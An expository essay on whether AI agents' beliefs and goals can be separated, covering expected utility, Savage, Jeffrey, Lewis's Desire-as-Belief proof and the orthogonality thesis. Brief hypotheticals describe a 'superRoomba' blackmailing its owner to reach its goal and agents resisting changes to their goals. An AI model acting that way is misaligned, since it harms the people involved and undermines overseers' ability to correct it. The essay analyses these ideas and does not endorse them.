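# Beliefs and goals in models of AI agents: whether they can be separated, and what follows for safety

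## What it means to divide an agent into beliefs and goals

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The standard model divides an agent into beliefs, which represent how things are, and goals, which are what the agent tries to bring about. In the mathematical version, the beliefs are a probability distribution, which assigns each possibility a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the agent thinks it is. The goals are a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. People who use the model usually also assume, often without stating it, that either part can change while the other stays exactly the same. We call this assumption the split.

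Much reasoning about AI safety relies on dividing an agent into beliefs and goals. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, shows why with the example of a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But a drone with a harmless goal will set the pizza down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the delivery address. The bomb delivery results from a bad goal and the highway delivery from a false belief, and the two problems seem to call for different repairs.

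### One decision in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the model with a long walk and an umbrella. The walker thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. For her, walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10, walking dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

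$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Taking the umbrella leads to the same outcome in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. If the walker maximises expected utility, she takes the umbrella.

Now change one number at a time.

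| | Probability of rain | Utility of getting wet | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | take |
| Only the belief changes | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 6 | leave |
| Only the goal changes | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 5.2 | leave |

A better forecast is enough to reverse the choice, and so is a milder dislike of getting wet. (A neighbour who sees only that the umbrella stayed at home can't tell which of the two happened.)

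In the last row the walker still ranks the three outcomes as she did at the start, with getting wet at the bottom, and only the distance between them has shrunk. A ranking alone is therefore not enough to guide a choice under uncertainty. *Values*, a page in a wiki on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), gives the example of an agent that can go left, where nothing changes, or right, where something good or something bad will happen. To choose, the agent needs some measure of whether the good outcome is worth the risk of the bad one.

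Utilities provide that measure. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, halfway between getting wet at 0 and walking free and dry at 10, so the walker would just as soon carry it as flip a fair coin between the other two outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every choice the same.

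### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can directly observe the numbers that represent an agent's beliefs and goals, so decision theorists infer them from the agent's preferences. A representation theorem is a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The three main frameworks differ in what they take as given.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Their agent chooses between lotteries, which yield prizes with fixed chances, as a roulette wheel does. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that its preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity), that it will accept some gamble on a bad outcome if the chance of that outcome is small enough (continuity), and that it satisfies independence, the axiom that matters most for the split. From these they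 derived a utility function. Because the chances come with the lottery, the theorem yields the agent's goals but not its beliefs. This is enough when the chances are known, as in a casino, but it does not help much with the mountaineer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), who must decide whether to try for a summit and judge for herself how far the weather statistics apply to that day.

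In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), one earlier theorem had used money as the measure of utility and derived probabilities from coherent betting, while von Neumann and Morgenstern had started with probabilities and derived utilities.

Savage began by distinguishing states, outcomes and acts. States are features of the world that the agent does not control, such as rain. Outcomes are what the agent ultimately cares about, such as getting wet. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Beliefs concern states and desires concern outcomes, so the framework assumes a version of the split before it states any axioms. We can find out which of two events the walker thinks more likely by offering her the same prize on either. If she prefers a bet that pays $100 when it rains to one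 that pays $100 when it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely. Savage showed that preferences obeying all his axioms determine a single probability function in this way, along with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

This method can fail when the prize is worth more in some states than in others. If the prize is an umbrella, the walker may prefer to win it in the rain because it is more useful then, so her preference doesn't show how likely she thinks rain is. To prevent this, Savage adopted an axiom that the ranking of outcomes is the same in every state. Under another axiom, the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

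The usual way to satisfy the first of these is to write the weather into the outcome, as in "an umbrella in the rain". But the theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns "an umbrella in the rain" to a day without rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an internal tension in the theory. It also raises what looks like a deeper problem, which is that Savage's version of the independence axiom is plausible only if the states do not depend on the act. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat her life span as a state, since smoking shortens it, so the modeller has to find a substitute, such as her body's propensity to react to smoke. To pick the right substitute, the modeller must already know which things the smoker believes to be independent of her choice, even though her beliefs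 were supposed to be an output of the theory. The clean separation of belief and desire in Savage's theory therefore depends partly on choices made by whoever sets up the problem.

Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, gave up the line. In his framework there is one set of propositions, and every proposition in it has both a probability and a desirability. "It rains" has both, and so does "I take the umbrella", which means that the agent has beliefs about its own acts. The desirability of a proposition $p$ is an average over the different ways $p_i$ in which it could be true:

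$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

This gives the same 4 as before for leaving the umbrella at home, but it also gives a figure for rain. If the walker thinks she is equally likely to have her umbrella or not, whatever the weather, the desirability of rain is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.5$. If she becomes certain that she will have it, the desirability of rain rises to 5, even though only her beliefs have changed.

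Savage's theory has basic outcomes whose utilities don't depend on the agent's beliefs. Jeffrey's theory has no such outcomes, because any proposition $p_i$ can itself be an uncertain prospect with further ways of being true. Jeffrey's agent can describe its problem, including the one about smoking and life span, without reformulating it, but its preferences no longer determine a single probability function.

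### Independence

The split between beliefs and goals depends mostly on the independence axiom. Wei Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, describes it informally as the requirement that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world does not depend on what it thinks happens in other possible worlds. Suppose A and B are outcomes that could happen if a coin lands heads, and C and D are outcomes that could happen if it lands tails. An agent that prefers A-with-C to B-with-C must also prefer A-with-D to B-with-D.

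The standard model requires this because it calculates the value of an act by scoring each possible world separately with the utility function and then taking the weighted average. That works only if "wet" has one score. If how much the walker minds getting wet in the rain depended on what she would have had in the sunshine, "wet" would have no fixed score to carry over from one forecast to the next, and so she would have no goal that stays the same while her beliefs change.

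In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to the claim that people satisfy the axiom. In his example, one of a hundred numbered tickets wins, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

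Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, because it is a sure thing, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, because they may well end up with nothing in either case and might as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. The last column is the same within each pair, so it cancels. The first preference then requires

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500)$$

and the second requires the reverse.

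One reply, which John Broome has defended, is to redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 comes with regret, so it is a different and worse outcome than winning nothing in Lottery 3. This makes the choices consistent with expected utility theory, but the same move could protect the theory from any counterexample. Lara Buchak's reply, which is more relevant here, leaves the outcomes alone and adds a risk function, which represents how willing a person is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad. Such an agent violates independence but still has probabilities and utilities, so dropping the axiom need not mean giving up beliefs and goals. It does mean giving up the idea that a rational agent can be fully described by beliefs, goals and a weighted average, because the agent also has an attitude to risk, which does not fit easily into either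 category.

Jeffrey's theory also uses a weaker axiom, averaging, which requires only that "p or q" be no better than the better of p and q and no worse than the worse. This axiom does not directly conflict with the preferences that Allais described.

### Three claims that often go together

Someone who says an agent has beliefs and goals may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

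The weakest claim is that a model with a belief part and a goal part describes the agent's behaviour. Representation theorems bear on this claim. Some philosophers think there is nothing further to establish. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses interpretationism, on which a system really is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Even at the level of description, the two parts may be hard to separate. According to the same paper, many philosophers who define belief by behaviour hold that nobody can specify what belief does without mentioning desire, or what desire does without mentioning belief. For example, expecting rain makes a person reach for an umbrella only if she would rather stay dry.

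A stronger claim is that the agent's internal mechanism has two parts, one that functions as its beliefs and one that functions as its goals. This does not follow from the first claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the missing step the Reality Condition. The condition is controversial because an agent that fits the expected-utility model also fits other models, including some in which it has incoherent degrees of belief and does not maximise expected utility. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* offer the modest defence that the expected-utility model may still be the best explanation of the agent's preferences.

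Commenters under Wei Dai's post disagreed about how to explain a dog that barks, gets jabbed with a hot poker, and then barks less. One said the dog dislikes pain as much as ever but now believes that barking leads to it. Another answered that a simpler mechanism would be enough, in which the connections that trigger barking get weaker. Both accounts predict less barking, but on the second there is only one change, in one place, and no fact about whether it was a change of belief or of value.

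Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, finds the same disagreement between disciplines. Philosophers tend to treat probabilities and utilities as psychologically real, while economists tend to treat them as a way of representing preferences. He favours the philosophers' reading for describing how agents behave, but thinks theories of how agents *should* choose need the economists' reading.

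The mechanism claim matters in practice for AI systems. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the idea of a war active inside a system does not show whether the system believes a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. Looking inside can distinguish the two only if something internal differs between them. Philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations would expect such a difference. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts their position with defining belief by behaviour. But successful behaviour does not guarantee that the difference exists. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep choosing well while an experimenter changes their surroundings. Given such an agent's utility function, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate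 causal model of those surroundings. The theorem does not establish how the agent stores that model, or whether it does.

The remaining claim, about design, is that engineers should build systems with these two parts, whether or not people and existing machines have them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, to other utility functions, partly because alignment may require a modular utility function that a user can specify. Beliefs can be a component too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat the prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees evidence, as something the designer installs.

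Designers may also separate beliefs from goals in a system's model of its user. An assistance game is a formal model in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Designers may assume that the AI can learn the facts independently of what the human believes, and needs to infer only the human's tastes from their choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies this assumption as a source of misalignment, because a human and an AI with the same tastes but different beliefs may still decide differently.

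### Four safety inferences that use the split

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a very capable system need not want anything that people would approve of.
2. An AI can correct a person's false beliefs and keep the person's values, as it would for humanity as a whole under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.
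3. When a system does harm, either it was mistaken about the facts, like the drone with the wrong map, or it had a bad goal.
4. A system can have knowledge without having goals, or its designers can take out one goal and put in another while leaving what it knows alone.

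## The case for keeping beliefs and goals apart

All four inferences assume that an agent can learn about the world without coming to want different things. David Hume gave the best-known defence of that assumption in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he called reason the slave of the passions. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, takes "reason" here to mean the faculty that regulates belief, and "passion" to cover all desires, including calm ones. On this reading, people act to serve their desires according to their beliefs. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, state a related but stronger claim that no belief requires a corresponding desire, or vice versa, even in a perfectly rational agent.

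### Direction of fit

Hume argued that a desire is not a copy of anything. A belief represents the world as being a certain way and is false if the world is not that way, whereas thirst represents nothing and so cannot be false. Philosophers now usually describe this contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, call this account the most influential modern version of Hume's claim, though they reject it.

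In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "butter" is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, and the shopper should put the margarine back. Similarly, a mismatch with the world is a reason to change a belief but not a desire. If the walker with the umbrella wants a dry day and sees rain, she should stop believing that the day is dry, but the rain is no reason to stop wanting a dry one.

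Beliefs and goals can be separate only if "goals" means what an agent wants for its own sake. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. When he finds out, he will stop wanting the drink, although he will want gin as much as before. Defenders of the separation therefore apply it to final goals, such as the gin, and treat his desire for this particular glass as a product of that goal and his belief about what the glass contains.

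Direction of fit is harder to use as a test for which states are beliefs. Wishful thinkers keep beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and people often drop a desire once they see that they can't satisfy it. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one person reported being willing to adopt a groundless belief to make friends with people who hold it. Another replied that anyone who has to try already disbelieves it. If direction of fit is a rule about how beliefs and desires *should* change, these cases violate the rule but don't refute it. But such a rule does not establish that any particular agent, human or artificial, follows it.

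### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied Hume's idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis, from a 2012 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that was brilliant at making paperclips and had no other goal would count as intelligent, however pointless that goal seems to us.

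If Hume was right, a sufficiently intelligent machine could discover what is good without wanting it, because it would also need a desire to do what is good. This would answer the objection that such a machine would want what is good simply because it had discovered it. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have another desire strong enough to override the ones its moral beliefs gave it, or it might become very intelligent without forming moral beliefs. It might even be very good at bringing about strange outcomes without having anything inside it that corresponds to beliefs and desires, so the thesis does not strictly depend on the split between them.

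Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weaker one, which is close to Bostrom's, is that an agent can exist with any level of intelligence and any kind of goal. The stronger one is that making an intelligent agent pursue a given goal involves no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal".

His main argument starts with an alien who offers people a large payment for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would produce, or searching for a plan that produced a great many. Those calculations don't depend on why people want the paperclips, so it should be possible to build an agent that does the same calculations and acts on the results without being paid, simply because it wants paperclips. The qualification about tractability covers goals that nobody could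 work out how to achieve. If the alien offered to pay for one of those, people would be stuck, and so would an agent that wanted it for its own sake.

This is a good argument that planning ability can serve any goal the planner already understands. It is a weaker argument about how goals and intelligence will go together in the agents that people actually build, since training may produce some combinations much more often than others. It also starts with a finished planner and a fixed goal, so it does not cover what happens to the goal while the agent is still learning. (The researcher Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, on which goals depend partly on the agent's concepts, is a challenge to the strong version.)

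One reply is that agents have a reason to keep their goals. An agent that wants paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if it comes to want something else, so it will try to prevent the change. A commenter under Wei Dai's post made the same point about animals, saying that any change in an organism's ultimate values looks bad by its current values. But this argument applies only to agents that can foresee how they will change and act to prevent it, which probably excludes most animals and may exclude an AI system during training.

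### Practical reasons for the split

Wei Dai asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. The most concrete answers, including his own, are about convenience.

His own first suggestion is that keeping beliefs and goals apart saves computation. When evidence arrives, an agent with probabilities and utilities updates only the probabilities. Two probability functions could represent the same preferences, but the agent would then have to update both, which is twice the work.

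Wei Dai also thought the split makes it easier to share information. Suppose the walker's friend has spent a week studying weather charts. If they have the same prior and she trusts him, he can tell her that the chance of rain is 70%, and she can adopt that figure without seeing the charts and combine it with her own feelings about getting wet. If he gave her one number that mixed the chance of rain with how much he hates it, she couldn't use it without knowing how much he hates rain. Wei Dai tentatively suggested that evolution may therefore have favoured people with similar priors, and moved most of their differences into their utilities. This would explain why a group benefits from drawing the line between beliefs and goals in the same place, but not why the line has to be in that place.

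Another commenter argued that beliefs without values in them are easier to reuse. An ambulance driver and a burglar can use the same street map, but if the map marked how useful each street was to burglars, the driver would have to work around the marks. The commenter thought humans separate beliefs from values to some degree for this reason, and that sea slugs and Roombas (robot vacuum cleaners) don't because the extra complexity isn't worth it for them. AI designers who separate a world model from an objective aim for the same benefit.

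The Roomba led to a long argument about what the split between beliefs and goals adds. If someone lifts a Roomba off the floor, its wheels keep turning. If someone replaces its suction with a can of black spray paint, it will paint the floor black. One commenter imagined a "superRoomba" that has a model of the world with itself in it. It would work out what had happened and find another way to get the floor clean, even if that meant blackmailing its owner. Unlike the ordinary machine, it would keep producing a clean floor whichever trick people played on it, as one would expect if its goal stayed the same while its beliefs changed. Someone objected that engineers could get from one machine to the other by adding one sensor at a time, so there is no point at which beliefs and values appear. This seems right, but it shows only that the split comes in degrees.

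Limited memory complicates the case for separating beliefs from goals. An agent that can't store every belief must use its values to choose which ones to keep and update. A birdwatcher and a builder who walk down the same street will come home with different beliefs, all of which may be true. So if an engineer changes such an agent's goal, its beliefs will gradually change too, even if nobody edits them directly.

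Another explanation, a deflationary one, was that the split is useful but not fundamental. People can write down a prior for a narrow problem, feed it to an automatic tool and get a conclusion back, but nobody knows how to write down the rest of their preferences. On this account, "belief" is the part of preference that people have managed to formalise, and "value" is whatever is left over.

### Probabilities that do not come from choices

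Savage justified probabilities by inferring them from an agent's choices, which makes beliefs depend on preferences from the start. In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes instead justified them from requirements on reasoning alone, using a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946. The requirements are that degrees of plausibility are real numbers, that they respond to evidence in the direction common sense expects, and that any two valid ways of working out a conclusion give the same number.

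The important step concerns "A and B". Given background information $C$, its plausibility $w$ should depend only on how plausible $B$ is, and on how plausible $A$ is once $B$ is true:

$$w(AB \mid C) = F\big(w(B \mid C),\; w(A \mid BC)\big)$$

With three propositions there are two orders in which to do the combining, and they have to agree:

$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))$$

Cox showed that, under some smoothness conditions, one can rescale the numbers so that $F$ is ordinary multiplication. This gives the product rule of probability, and a similar argument about $A$ and not-$A$ gives the rule that their probabilities add up to 1. The derivation contains no bets, prizes or preferences.

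Defenders of the split argue that beliefs can be judged by their own standard, separately from goals. We can ask whether a weather forecaster is consistent and has used her evidence properly without asking what weather she wants.

Joseph Halpern found a counterexample to the theorem for an agent that considers only finitely many propositions, so the derivation needs extra assumptions. The rules also leave the prior mostly open, and Jaynes's principles for choosing one remain controversial. Jaynes accepted that probability and utility are on an equal footing when deciding what to do. His argument is about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, and it would not help anyone find the beliefs in an agent whose workings they did not already understand.

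### Lewis's proof

In 1988 David Lewis tried to prove that one way of linking beliefs and goals is impossible. He argued against the view that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If that view were true, a rational agent who learned what is good would come to want it.

Write $A^\circ$ for the proposition that $A$ is good. Lewis ignored degrees of goodness, so that $A$ is either good or not, and scaled desires to run from 0 to 1 so that they could equal probabilities. The view, which he called Desire as Belief, is then

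$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

for every proposition $A$ and every rational agent, whatever her other beliefs. $V$ is Jeffrey's desirability. Lewis published a simpler version of the proof in 1996, which Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out in roughly these steps:

1. Learning that $A$ is true does not change how much the agent values $A$. This is the invariance assumption. Learning $A$ leaves the weights in Jeffrey's average alone, so if she values each complete way the world could be as she did before, the average stays the same.
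2. Desire as Belief must still hold after she has learned $A$. By then her belief that $A$ is good has become $P(A^\circ \mid A)$, so this is also how much she now values $A$.
3. It follows that $P(A^\circ \mid A) = P(A^\circ)$. Whether $A$ is true must have no bearing on whether $A$ is good.
4. Ordinary learning can destroy this independence, even if the agent starts out with it.

The last step is easy to check with numbers. Let $A$ be the proposition that a friend takes a job abroad. The agent thinks it is 50% likely that he will take it and 50% likely that it would be good if he did, and she treats the two as independent. Then someone who knows whether each is true tells her that at least one is.

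| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He takes it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He takes it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He does not take it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He does not take it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that taking it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that taking it is good, given that he takes it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to Desire as Belief, her desire that he take the job should now be 2/3. If she then hears that he has taken it, her belief that this is good drops to 1/2, and her desire must drop too. But by invariance, the news should leave her desire unchanged, so Desire as Belief and invariance can't both be right.

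Nothing depends on the choice of 1/2. If $A$ starts with probability $a$ and $A^\circ$ with probability $h$, and the two are independent, then learning that at least one is true raises the probability of $A^\circ$ to

$$\frac{h}{a + h - ah}$$

while its probability given $A$ stays at $h$. When both start at 0.1, the two figures are 0.53 and 0.1. Hájek and Pettit point out that because the gap can be so large, it doesn't help to weaken the thesis so that desire is only nearly equal, or proportional, to belief.

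Lewis's original proof used a kind of learning in which evidence shifts some probabilities without making anything certain. The probability of $A^\circ$ then changes linearly with the shift, while the desirability of $A$ changes as a ratio of two linear functions, so an equality between the two that held before the shift generally fails after it.

If its assumptions hold, the proof means that no fixed list of propositions of the form "A is good" can serve as a utility function for every rational agent. This supports the split only narrowly, because it rules out one exact equation between beliefs and desires and leaves looser connections open. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Humeans deny a different claim, that a belief can be a desire or must bring one with it in any mind. On this view, they can still agree that *rational* people want what they believe to be good.

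The proof also concerns ideal agents. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) contains a stronger version of the result, but allows that an opponent may avoid the result by restricting it to "hyper-idealised" agents or by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which values acts by what they cause. The theorem does not apply to a human brain or a trained network that does not update its beliefs in the Bayesian way.

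### What the replies give up

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reduce the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that the desire for $p$ always equals the belief that $p$ is desirable. The second is that learning $p$ never changes the desire for $p$. The third is that whether $p$ is true is sometimes correlated with whether $p$ is desirable. A Humean rejects the first claim, but one can also keep it and reject either of the others.

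Bradley and List remove the correlations by describing each possible world as a pair, with one part containing the physical facts and the other the facts about what is good. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. If $p$ is purely physical and "p is desirable" is purely evaluative, the two are independent and stay so whatever physical facts the agent learns. The message about the friend's job caused trouble because it mixed the two kinds of fact, and this version of the thesis does not cover such learning. The drawback is that nothing the agent learns about the physical world can change her mind about what is good. This is an odd way to defeat the Humean, because it joins desire to belief by putting a very similar split inside belief.

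The alternative is to reject invariance, which Bradley and List make plausible with an example. A decathlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres will prefer a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers. If he learns that he will sprint unexpectedly well, he may prefer the opposite standard. So how he ranks entire worlds depends on what he expects to happen in them.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* goes further and argues that invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's usual formulation, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something already certain is no news. Suppose a student thinks she has a 50% chance of passing an exam, and news of a pass would be worth 1 to her and news of a fail −1. If her estimate rises to 90% and the difference between the two values stays at 2, a pass is worth only 0.2 and a fail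 −1.8, because the probability-weighted average must remain zero. The same objection applies to *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, a later negative result that also relies on invariance.

A Humean can answer that nothing the student cares about has changed. On a fixed scale where a pass is worth 2 and a fail 0, only the average she compares them with has changed. Even without invariance, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* finds that Desire as Belief fails if there are only two levels of goodness. The view that survives is closer to Broome's (1991) proposal, in *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its *expected* goodness. Broome recommends this to both Humeans and anti-Humeans, so it does not settle the dispute between them. The proposal is consistent with decision theory only if the content of the propositions about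 value can vary.

Hájek and Pettit make that variation their main reply. Lewis assumed that "A is good" is the same proposition for every agent at every time. Suppose instead that it means something like "I approve of A". Then the proposition changes with the speaker's beliefs and desires, and may do so in just the way needed to keep the equation true. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire there is *some* proposition that the agent believes to the same degree. A more serious problem is that if one person calls a thing good and another denies it, each is reporting their own attitude and both may be right, which leaves them nothing to disagree about. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds will treat a difference in attitude as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, so they can still argue about that. This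 answer may work for humans, but similarity of minds is a poor assumption to make about a machine.

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the equation itself. On his version the desire for $A$ equals the belief that $A$ is good *given that A is true*:

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ \mid A)$$

In the job example, this is 1/2 before the message, after it, and once the friend has gone, so the contradiction disappears. Price gives up the idea that desiring $A$ matches believing any single proposition, and has to defend a conditional belief instead.

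Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to $V(A) = P(G \mid A)$, where $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He did not try to refute this version but objected, in Campbell's reconstruction, that it is more extreme than the view under discussion because it gives all rational agents the same ultimate desire. Campbell thinks Price could avoid this by letting $G$ be a different proposition for different agents. But then two agents with the same beliefs can want different things because they have different $G$s. Each agent's $G$ is effectively a goal, equivalent to a utility function that assigns 1 to worlds where $G$ is true and 0 to the rest.

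Campbell also raises his own objection to Lewis. He argues that anyone who accepts Desire as Belief must take $P(A^\circ)$ to be a conditional probability, the probability that something good happens given $A$. If so, $A$ and $A^\circ$ can't be treated as two separate propositions, as they are in the table, and Lewis's argument begs the question. But in 1976 Lewis had published another proof, that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional one. Campbell replies that this older result is controversial. If it holds, though, his objection also leads to Lewis's conclusion.

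An agent could still satisfy the equation for one particular set of beliefs, but Schwarz shows in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief* that it would have strange opinions. He imagines Frederic, who wants only that whatever ought to happen does happen. Let $G$ be the set of worlds Frederic wants, and let $A$ be a proposition that is true in some of these worlds and in no others. Given $A$, Frederic is certain to be in $G$, so he must be certain that $A$ ought to be true. Given not-$A$, he still has some chance of being in $G$, so he must also think it possible that not-$A$ ought to be true. Frederic therefore has to believe that there may be real moral dilemmas, in which a thing and its opposite are both required, merely because his desires match his beliefs.

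The version that matters most for the orthogonality thesis is the one Lewis's proof does not cover, in which $G$ is the same for everybody. If it were true, every fully rational agent would have the same final goal, and a rational machine could be devoted to paperclips only if paperclips were what is good. To defend the thesis against this view, one has to rely on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, on which a machine can be extremely good at finding means to its ends without being rational in this further sense.

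## Why an agent's choices do not settle which part is belief

The dispute over Lewis's proof is about agents whose probabilities and desires we already know. An economist studying a shopper, or an engineer studying a trained system, usually sees only what the agent chooses and has to work back to what it believes and wants. In the umbrella example, a single choice was not enough to tell a better forecast from a milder dislike of getting wet. Savage's theorem derives one probability function from a complete set of preferences, but it depends on an assumption that no set of choices can confirm. Jeffrey's theory does without that assumption, and there the same preferences usually fit a family of probability functions.

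### When the same prize is not worth the same

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If he can win $100 by betting either on her survival or on a fair coin toss, he will bet on her survival, because he could not enjoy the money without her. Anyone who applied Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live. Savage replied that outcomes should be described finely enough that their value no longer depends on the state. He accepted that people would then have to consider some very strange outcomes, such as being hanged without any harm to their health or reputation.

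Aumann's story includes the man's real opinion, so we know that the inference is wrong. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example that doesn't include the agent's real opinion. In a simplified version, a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2. An agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in state 1 and a ticket that pays $1 in state 2. In either state, twice as much money is worth twice as much to the agent.

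If a dollar has the same value for the agent in both states, the tickets can be equally good only if the states are equally likely. But perhaps the yen has the same value in both states instead. The ticket on state 1 pays 100 yen and the ticket on state 2 pays 200, so state 1 must then be twice as likely as state 2 to make up for the smaller prize.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What a $1 ticket pays, in yen | 100 | 200 |
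| Probability, if dollars have constant value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability, if yen have constant value | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Offering the agent more tickets does not help. Take a ticket that pays $x$ dollars in state 1 and $y$ dollars in state 2. With constant dollars its expected utility is $(x+y)/2$. With constant yen it is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(100x) + \tfrac{1}{3}(200y) = \tfrac{200}{3}(x+y)$$

This is always the same multiple of the other figure, so the two descriptions rank every possible ticket in the same order.

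Watching the agent learn does not distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose it sees evidence that is three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. Its probability for state 1 rises to 3/4 under the dollar description and to 6/7 under the yen description, but under both, a $1 ticket on state 1 is now worth three times as much as a $1 ticket on state 2.

The general version uses a state-dependent utility function, which gives each outcome a separate number in each state. If an act $f$ leads to outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$, its expected utility is

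$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u_s(f(s))$$

Only the products $P(s)\,u_s$ affect what the agent chooses. If the agent gives every state a positive probability, we can replace $P$ with any other distribution $P'$ that also does, and multiply each $u_s$ by $P(s)/P'(s)$. The products stay the same, and so do the choices. So if utilities can vary freely between states, the agent's choices are consistent with almost any beliefs. A man who pays a lot for flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or he may think he would badly need the money after one.

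Savage's axioms do not remove this freedom. They require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state and to bet on the same event whatever the prize. The currency agent does both, whether its outcomes are sums of dollars or sums of yen. It prefers more money in both states, but money could still matter twice as much to it in one state as in the other. Savage's theorem also needs infinitely many states, which a modeller can supply by adding an endless series of coin tosses that the agent does not care about.

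Savage gets a single probability function by also stipulating that each outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms guarantee that a modeller can describe the agent this way, but not that the description is true. In the currency case, the modeller fixes the agent's beliefs just by choosing which currency to write the outcomes in.

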